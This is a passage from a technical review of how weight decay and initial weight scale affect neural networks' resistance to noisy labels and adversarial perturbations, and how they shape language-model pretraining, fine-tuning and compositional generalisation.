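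| 80% | 59.28% | 68.32% | 73.86% |

The corrections helped at every noise level, but ELR was better when 80 per cent of the labels were wrong. At that level, most examples need a correction, so the assumption that errors are rare no longer holds. On Clothing1M, a million shopping images with labels taken from the surrounding text, training with the corrections reached 73.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.1 per cent for ordinary training.

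In these experiments, only the corrections start near zero, while the network's weights are initialised normally and have ordinary decay. The results support the theory that tiny starting values favour sparse solutions, but they do not show that a network with small initial weights would resist wrong labels without the corrections.

### Very wide networks

Wrong labels can also reverse the benefit of width. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* that test loss sometimes rises again in very wide networks, after the usual double descent. They call this rise the final ascent.

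They derive it for a linear network with a random first layer and an L2 penalty on the output weights, trained on many more examples than inputs. Without a penalty, the error from label noise is at its maximum whenever there are at least as many hidden units as inputs. With their scaled penalty set to 1, their formula gives 21 per cent of that maximum when the two numbers are equal, 81 per cent when there are ten times as many hidden units as inputs, and 98 per cent when there are a hundred times as many. A wider network can produce the same output with smaller weights, so a fixed penalty restrains it less.

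This explains why, surprisingly, a stronger penalty made the final ascent more pronounced in their experiments. The penalty often lowered the test loss, but it helped networks of intermediate width most. When networks were trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels, test loss showed ordinary double descent at a penalty of 0.0005 and a final ascent at 0.001. More data weakened the effect. On MNIST with 60 per cent wrong labels, the ascent appeared when Xue and colleagues used a twentieth of the images but not when they used half.

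Wider networks do not always do worse. In Liu and Lu's arithmetic experiments, test accuracy kept improving or levelled off as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit every label. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that enlarging a linear model never raises its error when the best penalty is chosen for each size. The final ascent is compatible with this proof, which does not cover a penalty held fixed as the model grows. A decay strength that works well with noisy labels in one network may therefore be too weak in a much wider one.

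## Do they protect against noisy or adversarial inputs?

An attacker can exploit frozen weights by altering inputs that never varied during training, such as pixels that were always black. Melamed and colleagues calculated how sensitive frozen weights make a network with a hidden layer to such changes, and how much the sensitivity falls with smaller initial weights or weight decay.

### Sensitivity outside the data

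Their network has d inputs and m ReLU units:

f(x) = Σ u_i σ(w_i·x)

Gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights w_i, while each output weight u_i stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The sign of the output gives the predicted class. All training inputs lie in a subspace, like points on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, and ℓ dimensions of the input space are at right angles to it.

As in the linear model, training never changes the part of w_i outside the subspace. This part has no effect on the output for inputs inside the subspace, so the ordinary test error doesn't depend on it. It can affect the output only when a perturbation moves an input off the subspace.

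The gradient of the output with respect to the input measures this sensitivity. Outside the subspace, it is the sum of the untrained parts of w_i over the k active units, each multiplied by u_i. These are independent random vectors, so the squared length of their sum is about s²kℓ/m. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the length lies between

s√(kℓ/(2m)) and s√(2kℓ/m)

Both bounds are proportional to the initialisation scale s. For images of 784 pixels that lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, ℓ is 752. If half the units are active and s has its usual value of 1/√784, the part of the gradient outside the subspace has a length between about 0.49 and 0.98, typically 0.69. If the initial weights are a tenth as large, the length is between about 0.049 and 0.098. The bounds depend on the share of hidden units that are active, k/m, so the total number of units makes no difference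 if that share stays the same.

If the pixel values are around 1, the image has a length of about 28. Suppose the network's output for it is 2, which corresponds to 88 per cent confidence under the logistic loss. If the gradient stayed constant, a perturbation of length 2.9 outside the subspace would bring this output to zero. With a tenth of the starting scale, the perturbation would have to be about as long as the image.

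Shrinking the initial weights makes the network's decisions more robust because training still enlarges the weights inside the subspace enough to fit the labels, while those outside it stay small. Shrinking all the weights after training does not improve robustness in this way.

Weight decay has the same effect more slowly. After T steps, the gradient outside the subspace is smaller by a factor of

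(1 − ηλ)^T

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, this part of the weights shrinks tenfold in about 46,000 steps. Training with decay has exactly the same effect on it as starting with smaller weights and training without decay.

Units switch on and off as the input moves, so a large gradient does not prove that a small perturbation can change the answer. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that such a perturbation exists. It has the same direction for every input in the subspace, and only its length varies. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows no more than three hidden units in the 784-pixel example. They call this condition a technical limitation of the proof. For larger networks, the evidence comes from the gradient bounds and experiments.

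### Attacks on trained networks

Melamed and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane. With ordinary settings, the decision boundary passed close to the points, on both sides of the line. It was much further away when they divided the initial weights by three or added an L2 penalty. The same happened in a network with five layers. They trained all the layers in these networks, a case the theory does not cover.

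They then attacked three-layer networks trained on two datasets with 784 inputs: random points from a 28-dimensional sphere, and MNIST digits reduced to the 32 directions along which the images vary most. Before training, they divided the first layer's initial weights by various factors. They attacked 200 random points in each case using projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps that each push the output towards a wrong answer.

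Networks with smaller initial weights withstood larger perturbations, whether the attack could use any direction or only directions outside the data subspace. When the attack had to stay inside the subspace, the size of the initial weights had almost no effect, because sensitivity there comes mostly from what the network has learned.

Real images do not lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. In MNIST, 86 directions contain 90 per cent of the variance and 153 contain 95 per cent. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs per image, the figures are 98 and 216. The remaining directions have a little variance, so training changes the weights along them, though slowly. Reducing MNIST to 32 directions removed this variance, so the benefit may be smaller on unmodified images.

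In the attack experiment, only the first layer had small initial weights, which Kunin and colleagues would call an upstream initialisation. This kind of initialisation can also change which features a ReLU network learns. That change is unlikely to explain the result, because better features should also have helped against attacks inside the subspace.

If the subspace containing the data is known, a more direct remedy is to project each input onto it before classification, which removes any component outside the subspace. Several of the defences that Melamed and colleagues cite use this kind of projection. Like small initial weights, projection does not protect against perturbations that resemble real differences between images.

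### Random noise

Random noise changes the output through the untrained weights much less than an attack of the same size can. In the 784-pixel example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has a length of about 2.8 and typically changes the output by 0.07 through the directions outside the subspace. An adversarial perturbation of the same length in those directions could change it by about 1.9. At the usual starting scale, shrinking the initial weights should therefore matter less for random noise than for attacks.

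Very large initial weights can still do visible harm. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on images of a blurred spot. The network had to judge the spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other, with an additional input indicating the context.

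One experiment compared networks with initial weight scales of 0.01 and 3.0. Those with small initial weights were more accurate when Gaussian noise was added to the images, but those with large initial weights learned up to ten times faster.

In networks with small initial weights, the hidden units had learned to respond mainly to the position that mattered in the current context and to suppress the other one. In networks with large initial weights, the hidden activity still reflected both positions, because the first layer had stayed close to its random initial weights. A network that suppresses an irrelevant position should also suppress much of the noise in it, which plausibly explains the difference in accuracy.

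Flesch and colleagues then compressed the hidden activity by keeping only its strongest independent patterns, or principal components. Networks trained from small weights needed six components to account for 95 per cent of the variation and three for full accuracy. Networks trained from large weights needed nine and eight, respectively. The networks with small initial weights therefore tolerated damage to their internal activity as well as noise in their inputs.

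These results are stronger evidence against very large initial weights than for unusually small ones, because a scale of 3.0 is above the usual 1/√d for any number of inputs d. Woodworth and colleagues found the same pattern for ordinary test error on MNIST.

### Depth and the choice of initialisation

In deep networks, a modest difference in the initial weights can add up over the layers. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) derived upper bounds on how much the output of a ReLU network in lazy learning changes, on average, when its input moves by a small random amount.

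The bounds depend on how the initial weights scale with the number of inputs to each layer. LeCun initialisation gives the weights a variance of one divided by that number. He initialisation, the original form of the Kaiming rule, doubles this variance, which makes the weights about 1.41 times as large. In very wide networks, the bound for LeCun initialisation halves with every two layers added, while the bound for He initialisation stays the same. In narrower networks, another term makes the He bound grow with depth.

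In experiments on MNIST with networks of 2 to 10 layers, the output likewise became more sensitive with depth under He initialisation and less sensitive under LeCun initialisation.

This does not mean that deep networks should use LeCun initialisation. A ReLU layer discards about half of the signal's energy, and the larger He weights compensate for that loss. With LeCun's smaller weights, the signal fades from layer to layer, and Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks become difficult to train. Part of the apparent gain in stability may simply reflect smaller outputs.

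Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks of width m from weights with a standard deviation of 1/m², which is one millionth for 1,000 hidden units. These networks left the lazy regime and were much less sensitive than networks with He initialisation. However, the sensitivity measure does not take accuracy into account, and the theoretical bound for these networks covers only the early part of training. A network with tiny weights may be stable then only because it still gives nearly the same output for every input.

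### When stability means missing signal

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) describes a case in which lower sensitivity corresponds exactly to higher test error. The network learns a quadratic function from unlimited noiseless Gaussian data. The function is xᵀBx plus a constant that makes its mean zero, where B is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

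They measure sensitivity by the average squared length of the gradient with respect to the input and divide it by the same quantity for the target. They divide the test error by that of a model that always outputs zero. For a fully trained network with quadratic units, the two quantities satisfy

test error + sensitivity = 1

when the network and the input dimension are large. A network with too few units learns only the strongest directions of B. If these account for 60 per cent of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the test error is 0.4. A network that learns the target perfectly has a sensitivity of 1, while one that always outputs zero has a sensitivity of 0.

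The equation is a form of Pythagoras' theorem. The learned and missing parts of the target are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole target. Dohmatob and Bietti find the same relation in two kinds of lazy model under additional conditions.

In this setting, a small gradient is not an advantage in itself, because the correct answer also changes when the input changes. Strong weight decay could make a network less sensitive in the same way, by shrinking weights that carry the signal. The trade-off matters less for perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged, such as those outside the data subspace in Melamed and colleagues' experiments.

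Dohmatob and Bietti also state that large random initial weights make a lazy network more sensitive without changing its average test error. They report simulations that support this, but the claims about sensitivity and test error conflict when the network is at least as wide as the input dimension. The test error then tends to zero, and a quadratic function that matches the target so closely must have almost the same gradients as the target. With limited data, what remains of the network's initial function can add sensitivity, but it generally raises the test error too.

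### Why training can prefer a fragile network

The evidence so far concerns sensitivity left over from the initial weights. Two theoretical papers show that training can also produce fragile networks, whatever their initial weights. Both papers study two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss.

With these losses, the weights grow without limit, but earlier theorems show that their direction converges. In the limit, the network meets the first-order conditions for the smallest sum of squared weights that satisfies

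y f(x) ≥ 1

for every training example, where the label y is 1 or −1. This is known as margin maximisation. For a linear classifier, it also gives the greatest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. In a network with hidden layers, small weights do not guarantee a large distance.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for data that form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. A large enough training set contains examples from every cluster.

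Suppose there are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, half of them labelled positive, with their centres at right angles to each other. Each centre has length 100, and any two are about 141 apart. A robust network can use one hidden unit per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the unit inactive on the other clusters. If the examples lie almost exactly at the centres, changing this network's answer takes a perturbation of length 50.

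A linear classifier can instead multiply each cluster centre by its label, add up the results and divide by 10,000 to get its weight vector. The score is then 1 or −1 at every centre, and the classifier is always right. But the weight vector has length 0.1, so a perturbation of length 10 is enough to bring the score to zero. The perturbation contains a small multiple of every cluster centre, and their effects on the score add up.

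Frei and colleagues prove that trained ReLU networks share this weakness, even though they are not linear. The networks classify new examples well, but if each class contains a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) changes the answer for almost all of these examples. As the number of clusters grows, this perturbation becomes much shorter than the distance between clusters. The same direction, up to sign, works for almost every example and for every network that meets the conditions.

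Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had already proved a similar result for individual examples that are nearly at right angles to one another. If there are about as many examples as dimensions, d, a perturbation of constant length can change the answer on every training example, even though the inputs have length √d. The theorem covers only training examples and relatively small datasets. In experiments, the same small perturbation also changed almost all the answers on datasets with far more examples than dimensions.

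Both theorems hold for any network width and any initial weights, as long as training reaches a small enough loss. Frei and colleagues contrast this with work by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, who proved under certain assumptions that a network needs many parameters to fit its data without being too sensitive to small changes in its input. Extra parameters may make a robust solution possible, but gradient descent does not necessarily find it.

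Weight decay is unlikely to solve this problem either, because it favours small weights, and the fragile networks already meet the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that separate the classes with a given margin. These theorems do not cover weight decay, so they do not rule out that some strength of decay would help.

The theorems also fit the attack results of Melamed and colleagues. In the limit, every first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so weight components outside the data subspace become negligible relative to those inside it. The remaining fragility is in directions the network has learned. At any finite time, a network may be fragile both in these directions and outside the data subspace, and smaller initial weights directly reduce only the fragility outside the subspace.

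### Learning clusters separately

Min and Vidal (2024) argue in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that the same training method can produce a robust network with a different activation function. They study almost the same clustered data, but scale the cluster centres to length 1. Training starts from very small weights, so the hidden units' weight vectors again change direction before they grow.

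With ordinary ReLU units, Min and Vidal expect the units to align with the average of all the positive clusters or the average of all the negative ones. The resulting network generalises well but is fragile. They therefore replace the response of each unit with

σ(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU response by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. The unit therefore responds much more weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

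This changes how the unit turns during training. Suppose two positive cluster centres are at right angles, and the unit's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with one and 0.6 with the other. At p = 1, both centres pull equally, so the unit turns towards their average. At p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, the same as in the unit's current direction, so it does not turn. At p = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, which favours the nearer centre more than the current direction does, so the unit turns towards that centre.

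Min and Vidal calculated how large a perturbation must be to change the answer of a network whose units have aligned in one of these ways. They assumed that the clusters are compact or the number of dimensions is large.

| Number of clusters | Units aligned with class averages | Units aligned with single clusters (p ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
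| 400 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The value 0.71 is half the distance between two centres. If the centres belong to different classes, no classifier can be robust to longer perturbations of both, because the two perturbed inputs could be identical.

These figures apply to networks that Min and Vidal constructed. They conjecture that training from small weights produces such networks, and support this with a partial analysis of how the units' weight vectors change direction. They also trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on data from ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. The units aligned with class averages at p = 1 and with single clusters at p = 3, and the network with p = 3 withstood much stronger attacks.

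The same tiny initial scale can lead to either a fragile or a robust network. It allows the hidden units' weight vectors to settle into their directions early in training, but the activation function and the data determine those directions. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in a related setting, gradient descent turns each hidden unit's weight vector into a weighted average of the useful features.

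Min and Vidal also tested their units on real images. They trained networks with 500 hidden units to decide whether an MNIST digit was even or odd, a task in which each digit forms a natural cluster within its class. Networks with a larger p were more robust and slightly more accurate, even though the initial weights were the usual size and the units did not learn the individual digits. The benefit thus extends beyond the clustered model, but that model's explanation for it may not apply here. A larger p also improved robustness when Min and Vidal classified images using features from a pretrained ResNet.

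### Initial weights in graph networks

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) tests how the scale of the initial weights affects the robustness of graph neural networks to attack. These networks classify linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations. An attacker can add or remove links as well as change the items' features.

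The paper also gives a bound for ordinary networks. An input perturbation of length ρ can change the output by at most ρ multiplied by one factor for each layer:

2^t‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1)‖W*‖

t is the number of training epochs (passes through the data), W₀ contains the layer's initial weights, and W* contains the weights that training converges towards. The bound grows with the size of the initial weights and the length of training.

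This bound is a very weak predictor of actual vulnerability. After 30 epochs, 2^t is about a billion for each layer. Ennadir and colleagues note that a much slower-growing factor, which depends on the learning rate, can replace it. Even so, a rising upper bound does not prove that the true sensitivity rises. The contribution of the initial weights instead fades during training if the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards strongly enough in every direction, but this condition generally does not hold for networks with hidden layers.

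Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer graph networks on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of linked papers, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacks altered between 10 and 40 per cent of the links. They succeeded more often when the Gaussian initial weights had a higher variance. When the attacker could alter 30 or 40 per cent of the links, the choice of variance changed the success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points. Larger initial weights also made the networks less robust when the weights came from a uniform distribution or scaled orthogonal matrices.

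With longer training, accuracy on the original graphs rose and then levelled off, whereas accuracy under attack rose and then fell. Stopping near the peak in accuracy under attack kept most of the ordinary accuracy and gave better protection. The pattern resembles overtraining, except that it did not show in the ordinary test results.

Ordinary networks trained on MNIST with four common initialisation methods were similarly accurate on unaltered images, but under one strength of attack the accuracy of the best and worst methods differed by about 60 percentage points. This shows that initialisation can greatly affect robustness even when test accuracy is similar. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting scale, because the methods can differ in more than the size of the weights.

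### Weight decay in adversarial training

The most common defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, which perturbs the training inputs at each step to cause errors and trains the network to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. Unlike smaller initial weights, adversarial training acts directly on the network's sensitivity in directions it has learned.

Adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked new images peaks and then falls even though the network keeps improving on attacked training images. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* examines how weight decay affects robust overfitting in a large convolutional network, WideResNet 28-10, trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

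The experiments varied the decay strength λ and measured robustness on held-out images after every epoch. Robust overfitting was even clearer in the loss on attacked images than in the accuracy. Decay plays a similar role here to its role with noisy labels. It limits how closely the network can fit a finite set of attacked examples, which helps the robustness it learns carry over to new images.

The influence of a fixed decay strength changes during training because the size of the loss gradient changes. The paper therefore proposes adaptive weight decay, which adjusts the decay strength λ to balance the loss on attacked images against the penalty on the weights. It presents this as a way to improve robustness more than ordinary decay does.

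The result supports using decay together with adversarial training, but it does not show that decay alone protects a network trained on unaltered images. The held-out tests during training used an attack of only three steps. A longer attack can find perturbations that a short one misses, so these tests are better for comparing decay strengths than for estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed.

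## Does the account hold for large language models?

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Pretraining, its longest stage of training, usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 3.4 corresponds to a choice among about 30 equally likely tokens. The validation loss is the same average over text not used for training.

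Ordinary pretraining lacks the conditions under which the linear student overfits. Models usually have far fewer parameters than training tokens. A common rule, from 2022 work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, is 20 tokens per parameter, and many models use more. If each token counts as an example, the sample ratio r is 20 or higher. Most of the text also appears only once, so the model cannot fit the same noise repeatedly, and there is little overtraining to prevent. Developers nevertheless use weight decay, typically with λ = 0.1.

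### Decay as a higher learning rate

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay in single-pass training improves optimisation rather than preventing overfitting. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text. Training and validation loss were almost equal even without decay, but a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen an improvement of about 0.02 in larger models.

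The explanation depends on Adam moving every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, regardless of the size of its gradient. A step of this size rotates a short weight vector more than a long one, so the direction of the weights changes at an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which keeps the effective learning rate high.

A bound for linear models trained on random batches shows the advantage and the cost of a higher learning rate. After t steps, the error above the minimum is at most of order

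(1 − ημ)^t ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²

where w₀ contains the starting weights, w* the best weights, μ is the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² bounds the variance of the gradient noise. A higher η erases the influence of the starting weights faster but adds more noise. In the GPT-2 experiments, the runs with decay accordingly had a higher loss at first and overtook the others near the end, when the schedule had lowered η.

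D'Angelo and colleagues then trained models without weight decay and varied η to reproduce the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. With 32-bit precision, the loss curves matched throughout training. This is strong evidence for their mechanism in a small model at moderate decay, though they did not test the much stronger decay favoured in later studies.

### Training stability

The match failed in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format standard in language-model training. It stores only 7 bits of each number's fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format. Models without decay diverged in the middle of training even with the matched learning rates. In another test, with 1,024-token passages and η = 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training and did not recover. A decay of 0.1 or 0.3 prevented this, as did lowering η to 0.0006, but the lower η slowed training.

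In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) examine stability in a different sense. During gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise to about the stability limit of 2/η. Training then continues with oscillations, in a regime called the edge of stability. An L2 penalty adds λ to the curvature, so the curvature of the original loss should level off at 2/η − λ.

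Weight decay slowed the rise in curvature in both types of network tested. In a fully connected network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the curvature levelled off at about 80, well below the expected 99.98. In convolutional networks, it still reached the usual limit, but the oscillations died down faster. The proposed explanation is that shrinking the weights can itself lower the curvature. If this effect is strong enough to cancel training's tendency to raise it, the rise stops early.

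Even at a curvature of 80, some steps increased the loss, so a low curvature does not prove that training is stable. The experiments computed every gradient from the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and included no Transformers or adaptive optimisers, so they do not explain the bfloat16 failures in GPT-2.

### Stronger decay and fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for particular tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) tests how weight decay during pretraining affects a model's plasticity. Plasticity here means the ability to learn from further training, measured by performance after fine-tuning.

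They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks: six in step-by-step reasoning, five in language understanding and common sense, and one in safety. The table gives the best weight decay of the values they tried. The last column is for the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
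| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Training OLMo-2 on seven times as much text reduced the best weight decay for validation loss from 0.6 to 0.1. The linear student behaves similarly, since its best decay is inversely proportional to the number of examples when the loss is an average. But optimisation can also explain the change. Han and colleagues cite work that describes AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates, over a period set by the decay. A longer run may simply benefit from the longer average that a smaller decay gives.

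In the runs with 140 tokens per parameter, validation loss before fine-tuning was 2.609 at a decay of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Both models with stronger decay were nevertheless more plastic, doing noticeably better than the one with 0.1 after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks. Choosing λ by validation loss alone would therefore have selected the worst of the three for these tasks. The advantage of stronger decay also persisted when Han and colleagues varied other training settings in the OLMo-2 model with 20 tokens per parameter.

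They looked for possible causes inside the models. Stronger decay generally allowed a linear classifier to identify a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from the model's internal activity. Decay also lowered the rank of the matrix product that determines how strongly tokens attend to one another. Penalising the squared weights of the two matrices in this product amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on the product itself, as in the quadratic networks discussed earlier. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank, while the usual 0.1 left it almost full.

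Stronger weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss in OLMo-2 at 20 tokens per parameter, which qualifies the claim that decay has no regularising effect in a single pass over the data. But the gap kept narrowing above λ = 0.6, where validation loss was no longer improving, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better model. None of these measurements establishes what caused the gains after fine-tuning.

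### Training repeatedly on the same text

The theory should apply more directly when text is scarce and training repeats it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) considers this case because the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows only about 3 per cent. The researchers limited the training text to 200 million tokens.

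With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes through the text raised the validation loss of a 300-million-parameter model. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for the best number of passes for its size.

Kim and colleagues then tuned the decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Passes | Peak η | Best λ | Weight removed per step at peak η |
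|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.33 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 0.67 | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 0.33 | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.32% |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily with model size and closely followed

3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of about 3.8 for the smallest model and 3.5 for the largest. This agrees with the result of Nakkiran and colleagues that a well-tuned penalty prevents larger linear models from doing worse. The best λ was up to 32 times the usual value, but its increase with model size is partly a matter of units. AdamW multiplies λ by η, and the larger models had a lower learning rate, so the fraction of each weight removed per step did not rise steadily.

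Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models reduced the loss further. With an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, the estimated loss was 3.34, below the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The estimate fell to 3.27 when each model trained for more passes over the data with less weight decay. A plausible reason is that averaging cancels some of the noise that each model fits, so each model needs less weight decay.

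In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit when training on 100 million tokens. A model with 257 million parameters reached a validation loss of 3.88 with a weight decay of 0.1 and a tuned number of passes. Tuning the decay and learning rate as well lowered the loss to 3.42, equivalent to choosing among about 31 equally likely tokens instead of 48. The improvement cannot all be attributed to decay, because the learning rate and number of passes could also change.

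Experiments on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, isolated the effect of decay better. Raising only the decay, to the value tuned for the ordinary model, lowered the loss from 3.60 to 3.48. Earlier studies had reported that diffusion models learn more from limited text than ordinary models do. Much of that advantage disappeared once both had strong decay. The two types of loss are not exactly comparable, because the loss of a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true value.

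Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, likewise report that weight decay brings diffusion models little benefit in a single pass over the data but is useful in long runs over repeated text. They also recommend it for limiting the size of the weights in bfloat16 training.

The usual weight decay of 0.1 fails, perhaps because it acts too slowly. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained an ordinary model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. With a decay of 0.1, the validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 passes. At their learning rate of 0.0003, the decay timescale 1/(ηλ) was about 33,000 steps, more than three times as long. A decay of 0.5 shortens this timescale to about 6,700 steps, and it raised the average score on six tasks from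 46.83 to 49.95 per cent.

Dropout worked better than weight decay in that experiment. Gao and colleagues set a randomly chosen tenth of the hidden values in the fully connected layers to zero during training, which raised the average to 51.30 per cent.

The model also had five training tokens per parameter, so by this count it was not overparameterised. A linear student with independent inputs and r = 5 would overtrain only mildly. But neighbouring tokens in a text are closely related, and repeated training on the same text allows a model to memorise particular passages, so the number of tokens per parameter is a poor guide to when a language model will overfit.

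These results support strong weight decay for repeated text, but they do not prove that decay works there as it does in the linear student. For image networks trained for many passes, D'Angelo and colleagues propose that decay helps by stopping the training loss from reaching zero, so that random differences between batches keep pushing the network towards solutions less sensitive to changes in the weights. They found that networks with the same training loss and weight size could have different test errors, depending on the learning rate. Kim and colleagues' results are also compatible with this explanation.

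### Small starting weights and new combinations

Transformers with small initial weights can learn rules that others replace with memorised answers. The main evidence comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They set the initialisation scale to

s = 1/d^q

where d is the number of inputs to a layer. The usual value of q is 0.5, and a larger q means smaller weights. For d = 1,000, s is about 0.032 at q = 0.5 and 0.004 at q = 0.8.

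Their main task is a version of the task Xu, Lin and colleagues used to study condensation, again with two of the 16 symbol pairs withheld from training. The four symbols stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8, so the answer for 23 followed by the first two symbols is 29. The withheld pairs test whether the model has learned what each symbol means or only the answers for whole pairs.

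With a decay of 0.01, GPT-2 models with large initial weights failed even on new examples of familiar pairs. Models with intermediate initial weights handled familiar pairs but not the withheld ones, and those with small initial weights handled both. Stronger decay also made models more likely to learn the rule, and the pattern held on average over three runs per setting. In a simpler two-layer Transformer, small initial weights led to similar internal representations for different inputs that had the same value after the first operation, a sign that the model carried out the two operations in turn.

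Zhang and colleagues found similar benefits when they trained models to add. They used numbers from 0 to 999 but withheld all sums in which both numbers were between 400 and 600. Models with small initial weights or strong weight decay generally answered the withheld sums correctly. On COGS, a test of sentence interpretation, models with both small initial weights and strong decay did clearly better on new sentence structures after 20,000 training examples, although all the models scored above 99 per cent on familiar structures. Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Medium models on 40 billion tokens of computer code, with or without Wikipedia text. Smaller initial weights gave a lower validation loss on both datasets.

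Ali (2026) challenges the advice to make initial weights as small as possible in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*. In Ali's task, each of eight symbols rearranges 16 possible values, and 19 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols are withheld from training. Two-layer Transformers performed best on the withheld pairs when initial weights were about 0.8 times the usual scale, reaching 90 per cent accuracy. All 12 runs reached at least 84 per cent at 1.1 times the usual scale, but only 8 of 12 exceeded 50 per cent at half the usual scale. Without weight decay, accuracy stayed at 13 to 17 per cent whatever the scale.

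The timing of the decay also mattered. Applying decay only during a 5,000-step period in the middle of a 20,000-step run worked about as well as applying a weaker decay throughout. Applying the same decay during the first 5,000 steps left accuracy at 15 per cent, but starting it 400 steps later raised accuracy to 93 per cent. Under the update rule Ali gives, either schedule would directly remove only about 6 per cent of each weight over the whole run, so it is unclear why the effect is so large. The finding about timing also did not extend to modular arithmetic, where constant decay worked faster.

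### Separating decay from initialisation at scale

The largest tests combine small initial weights with strong decay. In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025), Hang, Yao and colleagues pretrained models with 0.9 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One had q = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, and the other had smaller initial weights (q = 1) and stronger decay (λ = 1). After fine-tuning, the second model scored 4.6 points higher on average over 15 benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 40.2 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent for the first.

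Before fine-tuning, this model's average advantage was only about 0.9 points. That fits the finding that weight decay during pretraining can help most after fine-tuning, although Hang and colleagues suggest that low-quality pretraining text limited both models.

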